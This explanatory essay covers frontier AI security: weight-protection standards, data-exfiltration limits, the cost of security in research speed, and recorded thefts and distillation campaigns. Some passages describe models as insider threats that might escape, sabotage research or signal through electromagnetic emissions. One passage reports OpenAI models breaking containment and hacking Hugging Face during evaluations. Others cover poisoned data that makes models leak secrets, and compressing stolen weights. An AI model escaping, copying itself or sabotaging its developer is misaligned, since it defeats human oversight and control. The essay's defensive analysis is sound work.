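The urgent steps included keeping copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and hiring outsiders to attack the company as a thief would. In 2024, RAND found that frontier developers had not fully implemented these steps. Five years was an example of how long the top-level measures might take, rather than a forecast. At that pace, a developer that began in 2024 would finish around 2029.

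The doubling of the layers, from two to four to eight, looks more like a rule of thumb than a calculation. The reasoning is that a state will know of flaws that the defenders do not, so some layers will fail and others must hold. The first four levels should "likely" thwart their attackers, but at SL5 a developer "could plausibly" claim only to thwart most of its attackers.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over the details of SL3. Their disagreement about the higher levels was more fundamental. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A developer that wants to avoid the expense of SL4 and SL5 can cite either group, because the first view implies that both levels are unnecessary and the second implies that SL5, at least, is futile.

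They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical. As a compromise, RAND suggests letting more people work with the model through software that answers their requests without giving them access to the weights. That would help with much everyday research, though someone must still maintain the software and the machines it runs on.

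### A draft standard for the highest level

RAND offered its levels as a guide for security teams, not as a standard. The SL5 Task Force has begun writing a standard for the top level, SL5, and published version 0.1 in March 2026 as *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). This version covers only what a developer must plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips, and leaves ordinary controls to existing government frameworks. The Task Force now gives its target date as 2028 or 2029, and wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

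About 100 people now take part on the technical side. The draft's acknowledgments list OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief as contributors, though neither necessarily endorses it. Three of the people listed also contributed to the 2024 study, so agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

Thiergart and colleagues assume the OC5 attacker, with 1,000 people and a billion dollars. They want to protect the weights, the research behind them, the model's inputs, which an attacker could poison, and its outputs, which an attacker could distill. Their work is meant mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research. They argue that at that stage, a model is worth more for the research it does inside the company than for serving customers.

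This assumption avoids the hardest problem in the 2024 study. RAND took for granted that a commercial model must be online, and concluded that nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet from the most capable states. The draft prohibits outside connections, so a developer could not sell access over the internet to a model kept under these rules. It would have to sell a less capable model or accept weaker protection for its best one.

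#### Buildings and networks

The building rules come from ICD 705, the directive that governs the rooms where American officials handle secret intelligence. Any computer with network access to protected information must be in a Red Zone, an enclosure with unbroken walls, floor and ceiling. Red Zones are shielded against radio leakage and have no windows except where safety codes require them. People enter one at a time through a pair of interlocking doors and may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. These rules apply to offices as well as data centers, so a researcher in San Francisco who used the protected network would have to work in such a room. The company's own security chief would certify the rooms, and Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may be worth less than government accreditation.

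Encrypted lines may connect several of these sites. Each line needs at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. The weights are kept in smaller isolated areas inside the network called Weight Enclaves, each in a single building. Only code that has passed testing and carries a valid cryptographic signature may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively.

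All work that touches the weights directly has to happen in an enclave. This includes training and interpretability research, which examines what goes on inside a model and is a large part of AI safety work. Safety researchers would therefore do some of their work under the lab's strictest rules. Experiments that the model designs would run on confined machines outside the enclaves, where the rules are looser.

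#### Suppliers and outside data

An attacker who alters a chip during manufacture can install a back door that bypasses every other defense. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want developers to require security features in purchase contracts while the chips are still being designed, and to test a sample on delivery. They also want developers to rank their suppliers by importance, extend the same requirements to subcontractors, and inspect critical parts for tampering, for example by X-ray.

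The draft treats outside data as another kind of supply. Text or code from the internet may contain material planted to make a model misbehave, so it must stay in a separate staging area while automated systems screen it and people review anything suspicious. Thiergart and colleagues concede that nobody knows how to reliably detect material planted by a sophisticated adversary. RAND left poisoned training data out of its study because it is rarely a step in stealing weights, and it avoided measures that needed new research, but a standard that also covers sabotage has to include such measures.

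#### The model as an insider

The draft counts a model as an insider threat if it tries to escape, as Thiergart fears, or to sabotage its developer's research. This version has no measures aimed specifically at that danger, but Thiergart and colleagues say the defenses against states largely cover it. For example, the shielding around the racks that hold the weights is mainly meant to stop spies from extracting information from the machines' electromagnetic emissions, but the draft adds that an advanced model might use the same emissions to send messages. A hawk who thinks the second worry is fanciful would still want the shielding. This is probably where the camps agree most firmly, since they can support the same equipment for different reasons.

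### Limiting how fast data can leave

The most distinctive defense in both documents is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. It works because a model is much larger than its answers. At 1 megabyte (a million bytes) a second, a thief would need a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to copy a file of 1 terabyte (a trillion bytes). At roughly six bytes per word, the same connection carries about 170,000 words a second, which is plenty for a building full of researchers.

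The limit works even if nobody has noticed the thief, because it does not depend on telling a thief from a legitimate user. It also gives the defenders time to find the intruder. If they do so in the first week, the thief has only part of a file, which is probably worth far less than the whole. At a tenth of the rate, the transfer would take 116 days, and the developer might have replaced the model by then.

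However, the thief may not need to transfer the whole file. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out that developers compress their models only to the point where they still run efficiently. A thief can compress them much further, accept some damage and repair it later by retraining. Brown, Rivera and colleagues report shrinking models by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss, which in their scenario cuts the transfer from months to days. The table applies those two factors to the 1-terabyte example.

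| Limit on outbound data | Full file (1 terabyte) | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 17 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days | 7.2 days | 28 hours |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 3.2 years | 72 days | 11.6 days |

The evidence for the larger compression factors is weak. The sixteenfold result comes from a model with 1.5 billion weights, about a thousandth the size of the model in the study's theft scenario. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. A model with 7 billion weights, which received less retraining, fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent when Brown and colleagues shrank it to about a tenth of its size. A model with random weights scored 27 percent. For a model ten times larger than that 7-billion-weight model, they measured how closely the compressed weights matched the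 originals but did not fully test what the model could still do. Larger models seemed easier to compress on that measure, which is a reason for concern about frontier models but does not prove that they would keep their abilities when compressed this much.

Even so, a defender has to base the limit on the smallest copy worth stealing, not on the full file, and nobody has published the size of that copy for a frontier model. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set thresholds, which they list among their open questions. They say developers will need other controls if the model is not much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary.

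That condition may be hard to meet in the case for which they wrote the draft. If each AI agent doing research writes 40 words a second, or about 240 bytes, a limit of 10 kilobytes a second would carry the full output of only about 40 agents. Thiergart and colleagues suggest discarding the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or moving the systems that need the most data inside. Moving those systems would add software to an enclave that is supposed to hold as little as possible.

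Limits on outgoing data protect a model less well when it runs a popular public service. Brown and colleagues assume about 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, or some 3 terabytes a day in total. Their example model takes up 3.6 terabytes, so a single limit loose enough for the answers would let the whole model out in little more than a day, even without compression. Splitting the traffic among 100 sites, each with its own limit, would stretch that to four months at any one site, but the developer would then have 100 copies to guard, and RAND advises keeping as few as possible. The difference between services may explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and severely harmful to it. The first group could be right about a research site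 and the second about a mass-market product.

Brown and colleagues, including Hendrycks, also tested defenses that alter the model itself. Training a small model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. A hidden watermark in the weights added little overhead and survived ordinary retraining, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. A watermark would help a developer prove that a model was stolen and work out when and where, but it would not prevent the theft.

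A limit on network traffic doesn't stop someone from walking out with a hard drive. It also creates more drives to steal, because the draft requires developers to use encrypted physical media to move anything too large for the limit between enclaves. That requirement might make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centers, and Thiergart and colleagues ask for ideas on how to do it. A limit doesn't protect research methods either, because a page of notes takes up about 3 kilobytes and would get through the tightest limit in the table in under a second. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accordingly gave algorithmic insights a separate scale and a list of 44 attacks.

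### Protecting weights while the model runs

Encryption protects stored weights, but chips must decrypt them to run calculations. Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while they are in use. The hardware sets aside an isolated area, decrypts data only inside it, and lets someone elsewhere verify which software is running there. The experts disagreed about much else, but they overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step. In 2024, RAND considered it feasible in the near term but not ready for commercial use.

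Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) explain in *CloakLM* that NVIDIA's version of confidential computing encrypts data on its way to the AI chip and controls which programs may read the chip's memory, but leaves the weights in that memory unencrypted. Encrypting them there would slow the model too much, because the chip reads them for every step of an answer. Someone with physical access to the machine might therefore get at them. Jain and colleagues put the added delay from confidential computing at roughly 10 to 20 percent and say that most models run without this protection.

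They propose software that scatters the weights around the memory, so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble. They say it slows the model very little. They present it as a way to make theft harder, and it would not help if the attacker had taken over the operating system of the computer running the model. It is therefore a useful extra layer against, for example, a dishonest data center operator, but not enough against a top-priority state operation.

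Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that protect themselves even when an attacker controls the host computer. Such a chip would hold its own keys, deny the host access to its memory, run only signed code and detect tampering, perhaps erasing its contents in response. According to the draft, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's processor for some of these protections, and manufacturers do not design against physical attacks. No commercial chip yet prevents an attacker from combining permitted operations to leak data.

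RAND recommended going further and building a device like the hardware security modules that hold cryptographic keys. Such a module uses a key on request but never releases it. A version for AI would accept questions and return answers, with no way to request the weights. This would nearly solve the problem of protecting a model while serving customers, although they could still distill it.

Nobody appears to have built a tamper-proof module for the weights of frontier models. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts ranked the most important work still to be done in AI security. They put a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI first, confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. The top priority is a task for diplomats and soldiers more than engineers. Three of the paper's authors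 work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers. They disclosed that some of the recommendations would be good for its business, but the hardware projects are not among those. Nevo, who led the 2024 study, is also a senior author of this paper, so both come from the same small circle.

The timetable depends on chip manufacturers. Security features take years to develop, and a developer that waits for a finished chip can no longer influence its design. Jain and colleagues put NVIDIA's share of the AI chip market at about 92 percent. A developer that doesn't design its own chips can reach the top level by 2028 or 2029 only if NVIDIA or a competitor decides soon to build what the draft asks for. Thiergart and colleagues do not claim to know that any chipmaker will.

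## Estimates of what strong security costs in research speed

A limit on outgoing data can't stop a researcher from leaving with a method in her head. To protect methods, a developer has to restrict what its staff may see, say and do, and these restrictions are likely to slow research more than any other security measure. RAND's July 2026 study of algorithmic insights describes them most fully. In it, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, and match them to the same five classes of attacker that RAND used for model weights.

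Of the 44 attacks on their list, 38 come from the study of weights and six are new. A spy can look over a researcher's shoulder, observe the office from inside or outside, or draw out a secret in friendly conversation. Former employees may take what they know to a competitor, and planted training data can make a model collect secrets and leak them. The experts thought even an amateur could carry out several of the 44 attacks, because those depend more on the defender's carelessness than on the attacker's skill.

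The main defense is compartmentalization. The company limits how many people know each important method and tries to ensure that hardly anyone knows them all.

### What each level asks of a researcher

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data at a frontier developer. Another team has a training recipe that saves a lot of computing power, and she needs to know how well it works with different mixes of data. If there are no compartments or other precautions, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. The table shows what changes at each level. Each level also includes the rules of the levels below it.

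| Level | New rules a researcher would notice | How Dr. Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Secure logins; monitored work computers | She opens the other team's files and reads the whole recipe |
| ISL2 | Company control of phones and laptops used for research; no sensitive messages by text or personal email; sharing only with teams that need to know | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary |
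| ISL3 | No personal devices or USB drives for research; limits on copying and screenshots; spot checks; a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment | A colleague cleared for the recipe writes a sanitized summary, and the system logs the transfer |
| ISL4 | Remote work only from approved fixed sites; approval for foreign travel; searches on leaving secure areas; disclosure of personal relationships that could create a risk; review of papers and social media posts | Two people approve the request, and the summary carries a marker that would identify her copy if it leaked |
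| ISL5 | No remote work on protected methods; no discussion of them outside approved areas; government clearance or similar vetting; work in one compartment only; bans on some travel; possibly housing on the site | She doesn't know who works on the recipe. Administrators pass on her request, and two people bring the approved summary on a drive |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the first two levels add little burden and that many developers may have reached them already. ISL3 starts to get in the way of research, though defense contractors already work under similar rules. ISL4 and ISL5 would probably change how the whole organization operates.

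From ISL2 upward, Dr. Chen gets a summary instead of the recipe. The summary answers her question, but if it raises another, she has to submit another request. RAND doesn't estimate how long each request would take. If it took three working days, a problem that needed five exchanges would take three weeks instead of an afternoon. She would also never see the details that might have given her a new idea.

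Compartments hide failed experiments as well as successful ones, so one team may repeat another's failures. The experts included knowing what does not work in their discussion of what counts as an insight. Compartments may also make coding assistants less useful. An internal assistant that can read the company's whole codebase may reveal one team's secrets to another, so each compartment might need its own assistant, with less information to draw on. ISL4 also bans assistants that send data to outside vendors. This would hinder a frontier developer less than other companies, since it can run its own model.

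The study doesn't give a percentage for any of these losses in productivity, and the people it consulted were not well placed to estimate one. Of the 20 experts, one was listed under AI research and one under AI safety, while the others came from various branches of security. They disagreed sharply about measures that would hurt productivity, mostly over whether the protection was worth the loss. Both sides generally accepted that strict security was needed and that it would hurt productivity.

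### The published figures

Both estimates of the slowdown cited in this debate are hypothetical. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner supposes that security might slow a developer by 10 percent. He argues that such a delay could be bad for one company but still good for the country if every company accepted it. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, mentions a 50 percent slowdown as something no company would tolerate, and adds that most measures have a much smaller effect.

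Others describe the slowdown without quantifying it. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post by a member of the safety organization Apollo Research, argues that many people in the field strongly underestimate how much strict security would slow research. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows AI companies' safety practices, calls SL5 very costly, mainly because it would slow development. Its author says this view rests on impressions from conversations with security people. The largest dollar estimate comes from *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, in which Nevo puts the cost of data centers secure enough for SL5 at tens of billions.

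| Estimate | Source | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent slower progress | Aschenbrenner | Guess, used as an example |
| 50 percent slower research or product development | Brundage | Guess, used as an example |
| Much slower research, especially safety research | *Implications of the AI Security Gap* | Guess, with reasons but no figure |
| SL5 very costly, and at least a couple of years to prepare | AI Lab Watch | Guess, from conversations |
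| Noticeable constraints at ISL3, a reshaped organization at ISL4 and ISL5 | Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | Guess, informed by 20 experts |
| Tens of billions of dollars for SL5 data centers | Nevo | Guess, with no calculation |
| SL5 available by 2028 or 2029, then six months to switch it on | Thiergart and colleagues | Target, not a forecast |
| 10 to 20 percent more delay when a model runs under confidential computing | Jain and colleagues | Reported figure, but for running models, not for research |

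None of these estimates measures research speed or comes from a model of how researchers work. No one has quantified duplicated work or lost recruits either. A developer could measure part of the slowdown by comparing how long experiments waited for approval before and after it introduced a new security rule. It may not want to publish the result, because competitors would learn something about its pace and its defenses.

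### How much delay is worth accepting

The largest slowdown worth accepting is the percentage by which leaks speed up the rival, multiplied by the share of leaks that security prevents. In the earlier example, stolen methods raise the rival's pace by 25 percent, so the leader loses a quarter of a month of its lead every month. If security stops all the leaks, the leader benefits as long as the rules slow it by less than 25 percent. If security stops only half of them, the limit is 12.5 percent.

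Aschenbrenner preferred working at 90 percent speed to losing the whole lead, but he chose the case most favorable to security, in which the rival would otherwise steal everything at once and the new rules would stop all of the theft. A hawk who believes China depends on stolen American methods should accept a large slowdown to protect them, while one who agrees with Toner that Chinese scientists make many of their own advances should accept a smaller one. If China keeps up mainly by distillation, as American agencies claim, secrecy inside the companies would prevent little of the copying, so it would justify very little delay.

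The leader could eventually lose its position if security measures slow its research, even if nothing leaks. A rival working at normal speed would erase a six-month lead in five years if the leader were slowed by 10 percent, and in one year if it were slowed by 50 percent.

These percentages describe progress, which may suffer less than staff productivity because it also depends on computing power. AI Lab Watch guesses that AI that made a company's employees ten times faster would only triple the company's rate of progress. If the same relation held for slowdowns, halving employees' speed would reduce progress by about 28 percent, and a 10 percent loss of productivity would reduce it by about 5 percent. Both figures are guesses based on another guess, and they leave out rules that waste computing power as well as people's time. For example, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that data centers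 training a model together might have to exchange their updates once a day on physical media. Expensive chips could sit idle between exchanges.

A company that accepts a slowdown alone also falls behind its American competitors. AI Lab Watch therefore thinks strong security requires coordination, though it notes that a company with unusually good security might win the government's favor. Coordination is difficult because developers can't easily prove how secure they are, so each will suspect the others of skimping on security.

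### Brundage's case for protecting weights

Brundage uses the term "security doomers" for people who think that developers cannot keep a determined state from stealing their systems, or cannot do so without slowing research too much. He agrees that no company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so any company that adopted every measure at once would risk falling behind, and that researchers annoyed by the rules could leave for a competitor. He also concedes that extreme measures might destroy the advantage they are meant to protect, because AI research depends on open conversation and wide access.

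Brundage proposes protecting the weights of the most important models and worrying less about the rest. Nearly everyone who uses a model, including most of the developer's own researchers, needs its answers, not the file containing its weights. A developer can therefore lock the weights in a guarded data center, allow only known types of requests and answers through, and require several people to approve any transfer of the weights. He compares this with the private keys behind secure internet connections, where a few organizations guard the most valuable keys very closely and billions of people still use the system every day.

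Brundage suspects that protecting a large share of the methods would be too burdensome. But a method is useful only to someone with the hardware to apply it, and governments can control hardware more easily than conversation. Most of that hardware runs finished models rather than training new ones, so he thinks that who has the best weights matters in the end.

Aschenbrenner is more hopeful about keeping methods secret. He thinks that only dozens of people at a company need the important details of a given breakthrough, even if many more need the general idea, and that the company could vet and monitor those dozens. He cites trading firms, which mostly keep their secrets even though an employee could ruin the firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour. But trading firms don't have to withstand a foreign intelligence service that has made them its top priority.

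Brundage's plan would prevent the theft of models but mostly accept the theft of methods, which can do more lasting damage. In the earlier example, stolen methods permanently removed three months of the leader's advantage, while a stolen ordinary model stopped helping the thief after six months. The plan is still the better choice if guarding the methods would slow research by more than the leaks would shrink the lead, but nobody can currently determine whether it would. The plan is also clearly better if the model can do AI research itself.

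Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow for a compromise. Some methods stay valuable for years and others for only weeks, so a company could apply strict rules only to those likely to last. They also say a company might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its methods at the second if it thought the weights were in more danger, which is close to what Brundage wants.

### Nevo's national sprint

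Like Mahmood, Nevo expects companies to spend too little on security if left to themselves. He wants the White House to coordinate a national program over the next two to three years. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure software without changing what it does. That could be a large job, since a leading developer may have billions of lines of code. Government hackers would attack strategically important AI systems every quarter with the methods of a hostile state, including physical break-ins and deception.

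The most expensive part is the data centers. The Defense or Energy Department would start with small pilot sites that could run models but not carry out their main training. In an emergency, these sites could also secure a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. Full-scale sites would follow, owned by the government and operated with private partners, as the Energy Department's national laboratories are. Nevo's figure of tens of billions is for these full-scale sites. He doesn't separate the extra cost of security from the cost of the chips, power and buildings that any large data center needs. A developer that used such a site might need less ordinary capacity, so the net cost could be much lower than the total.

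Nevo argues that having these tools ready does not in itself slow AI, because nobody has to use them until a model becomes important enough. This argument is more reasonable for chips and buildings than for people. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* warns that if a security team simply announced a finished SL5 system, staff would overwhelm the team with requests for exceptions they needed to do any useful work. New in-house tools also tend to contain more undiscovered flaws than popular public ones, because fewer people have used them. A developer that wants to be able to switch to SL5 in six months would therefore have to practice, which takes research time. Aschenbrenner also argues for starting early, because he expects the government to demand strict security eventually and thinks a sudden crackdown would slow research far more than a gradual one.

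Vetting has to start early too. In the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, only people with the highest of five grades of clearance may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Most researchers on the protected network would work in these zones, so they would need that grade. It involves interviews with the employee and people who know them, close monitoring, and restrictions that continue after the employee leaves. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether such private vetting is strict enough, and Nevo says better screening may require changes to employment law. Some good candidates would presumably go elsewhere, though it is hard to guess how many.

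### Safety research and outside scrutiny

Delay itself worries mainly hawks. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American developers and policymakers fear that slowing down unilaterally would give China the lead. Some safety advocates would welcome a slower pace if everyone accepted it. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said publicly that survival required coordination to slow the race. Security rules at American companies are a poor substitute for such coordination because they don't slow Chinese developers.

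Safety advocates also lose if the rules slow safety research more than other research, which *Implications of the AI Security Gap* describes as likely. The field has few general theories about how to make AI safe, so most of the work is testing the most capable model available and looking for holes in the systems that control and monitor it. This requires many people to run many kinds of experiments on the model that a security team most wants to restrict. Under strict rules, these researchers would wait for approvals, discuss their ideas with fewer colleagues, and get little or no help from the newest models.

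A small difference between how much security slows AI progress and how much it slows safety research could matter. Suppose a dangerous ability and the safeguards against it would each normally take 12 months to develop. If security slows AI progress by 10 percent and safety research by 25 percent, the ability arrives after about 13 months and the safeguards after 16.

The access Brundage describes would avoid some of this. Researchers who question a model or watch how it behaves need only its answers, and some interfaces already let users train a model further without receiving the weights. Interpretability research is harder to accommodate because it uses the numbers inside the model. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers for every word fragment. The record for a thousand-word text would be about 2.7 gigabytes. Sending it out of the enclave would take 44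 minutes at a limit of 1 megabyte a second, or three days at 10 kilobytes a second. The researcher could instead analyze the record inside and send out only the results, but every change to the code would then need testing and approval.

The Apollo researcher still wants the security, and calls these delays a minimal burden for companies whose technology might cause extreme harm. This is a concession from someone in the safety field, since much of the delay would slow safety work.

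Secrecy could also make dangers harder to notice. Compartments are meant to keep employees, including those who might object, from seeing the whole project. ISL2 includes protections for staff who report security problems. At ISL4, however, the company monitors the communications of staff who handle its most important methods, and reviews papers and posts that might reveal those methods. An employee who thought a model was unsafe might reasonably hesitate to tell anyone outside the company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues limited their study to preventing leaks, so they do not propose exemptions for regulators or outside evaluators. Hawks could accept such exemptions without giving up much if evaluators reported only the kinds of facts that Toner wants published.

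## What documented thefts, breaches and copying campaigns show

How much delay developers should accept depends partly on how often thefts happen and what the thieves get. The short public record includes a criminal case against a Google engineer, a few break-ins and, since early 2026, many accusations of distillation.

### An insider at Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the systems that train its AI models. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. The files described Google's own AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a custom network card. This know-how could help a competitor build better machines for training models, but the files included no models or weights.

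According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted material from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid detection. A Chinese startup, Rongshu, offered him the job of chief technology officer while he was still at Google, and in 2023 he founded a second company, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document saying the company had experience with Google's computing platform and needed only to "replicate and upgrade it." Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his badge so that he would appear to be at the office. According to the indictment, Google found the main uploads only after learning in late December 2023, 19 months after the first upload, that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive.

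Accounts differ on how much the former Google engineer took. Mint reports more than 500 files, and NDTV Profit cites more than 1,000 in a later indictment. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports about 14,000 pages, of which 105 contained trade secrets. If Infobae's figures are right, prosecutors treated less than one percent of the pages as containing trade secrets.

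In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department called it the country's first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August, ruling that prosecutors had not proved Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the trade-secret convictions, each carrying up to ten years in prison. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year less one day, about twice the top of the recommended range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing, and in October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

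The case is therefore weaker evidence of Chinese state espionage than it looked in January, but it is stronger evidence about Google's security. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the August ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble." If a feeble effort went unnoticed for 19 months, a trained agent would presumably do better. Ding's lawyers also argued that large numbers of Google employees and contractors could read many of the documents. The jury did not accept this as a defense, but compartmentalization is meant to prevent such broad access. RAND's ISL3 limits on copying would at least have made Ding's method harder.

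People often cite Ding's case in arguments about vetting foreign staff because of his nationality. But he was already a lawful permanent resident when he began copying files, and a citizen with the same access could have used the same method.

### Break-ins at OpenAI and Microsoft

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker copied details about the design of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed it, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

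The breach presumably exposed the kind of material that Aschenbrenner wants developers to protect first. He worked at OpenAI at the time, and afterward he sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to keep China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in 2024. He says the memo was part of the reason, and the company denies it.

Workplace chat is still a weak point. In October 2026 the blogger thezvi reported in *AI #192* that red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its flaws, had got into Anthropic's Slack through vulnerabilities in other companies' software. He adds that both Anthropic and OpenAI work mainly in Slack. The red-teamers did no known damage, but a spy reading the same channels could have collected methods for months without accessing the weights.

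Microsoft matters here because its data centers run OpenAI's models. In 2023 a Chinese hacking group used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins and read email at 22 organizations, including the US commerce secretary's. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that it still did not know how the group had obtained the key. In November 2023 hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service guessed the password of an old Microsoft test account and used the account to reach the email of senior executives and security staff. Microsoft noticed in January 2024 and said two months later that the hackers had used information from those emails to get into some of its source code.

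Neither group is known to have gone after AI models. But Microsoft spends far more on security than any AI startup can, and the Russians got in because one forgotten account lacked multi-factor authentication. RAND lists that precaution at SL1, the level meant to stop amateurs. Even a state with a thousand specialists will exploit a basic weakness if it finds one, so a developer that invests in isolated enclaves while neglecting old accounts may gain little.

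Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported in July 2026 that OpenAI models had broken out of containment during internal evaluations and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Hacking another company is different from a model copying its own weights, but the incident provides some evidence for Thiergart's worry about models escaping.

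### No confirmed theft of a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of a closed model's weights as of December 2025. No frontier developer appears to have confirmed one since.

Weights have also leaked after developers shared them. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week someone had posted the files for anyone to download. In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of Mistral's older models. These leaks therefore support RAND's advice to keep few copies more than they support any measure against hackers.

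The nearest thing to a theft since then happened at Fireworks AI, a California company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two intrusions in October 2026. In the first, a criminal group known for seeking money took billing information and credentials. In the second, intruders broke into a cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines and ran their own program on those machines. According to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays a Bloomberg report, the first group also gained access in some cases to datasets and partially created AI models. A business customer's unfinished model is worth much less than a frontier model, and access doesn't prove that anyone copied it. But attackers had reached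 model files at a supplier, which is one of the routes RAND warned about.

The absence of confirmed thefts is weaker evidence that none has occurred if thefts rarely become public. Suppose someone thought there was a 30 percent chance that a state had stolen a frontier model. If four out of five such thefts would become public, hearing of none should lower that estimate to about 8 percent. If only one in five would, the estimate should fall only to about 26 percent. The second assumption seems closer to the truth. Google missed Ding's main uploads for more than a year and a half, and OpenAI kept its breach quiet until a newspaper found out. Developers have commercial reasons to stay silent, and governments may not want to reveal how they learned of a theft.

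A low rate of discovery doesn't show that thefts have happened. China may not have tried very hard, since it is short of chips and already has free models only months behind the best. The public record is compatible with no thefts or with several, so people who want SL5 have to rely mainly on the judgment of RAND's experts and on classified information that outsiders can't check.

### The distillation disclosures of 2026

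There is far more evidence on distillation, although most of it comes from the companies that complain of it. Just Security notes that in February 2026 three leading American developers reported campaigns against their models. OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers. Anthropic gave the most detail in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

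Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. The three companies allegedly got around this by buying access from resellers that run large networks of fake accounts. When Anthropic bans one account, the reseller opens another. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic says it recognized the campaigns because coordinated accounts sent huge numbers of nearly identical prompts aimed at the same narrow skill. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed.

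Anthropic traced the accounts to particular companies through internet addresses and the technical records attached to requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The switch is persuasive evidence because an ordinary reseller's customers would be unlikely to move so quickly and in such numbers. But Anthropic has not published the records, so outsiders largely have to trust its attribution.

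On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, repeated the accusation in a memo to federal agencies. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes him as describing "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and the use of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its own rules. According to Fudan University in Shanghai, he called for government and companies to share information and coordinate their defenses, and proposed exploring ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. The State Department then instructed American diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, in a cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *US State Department upgrades AI theft accusations*.

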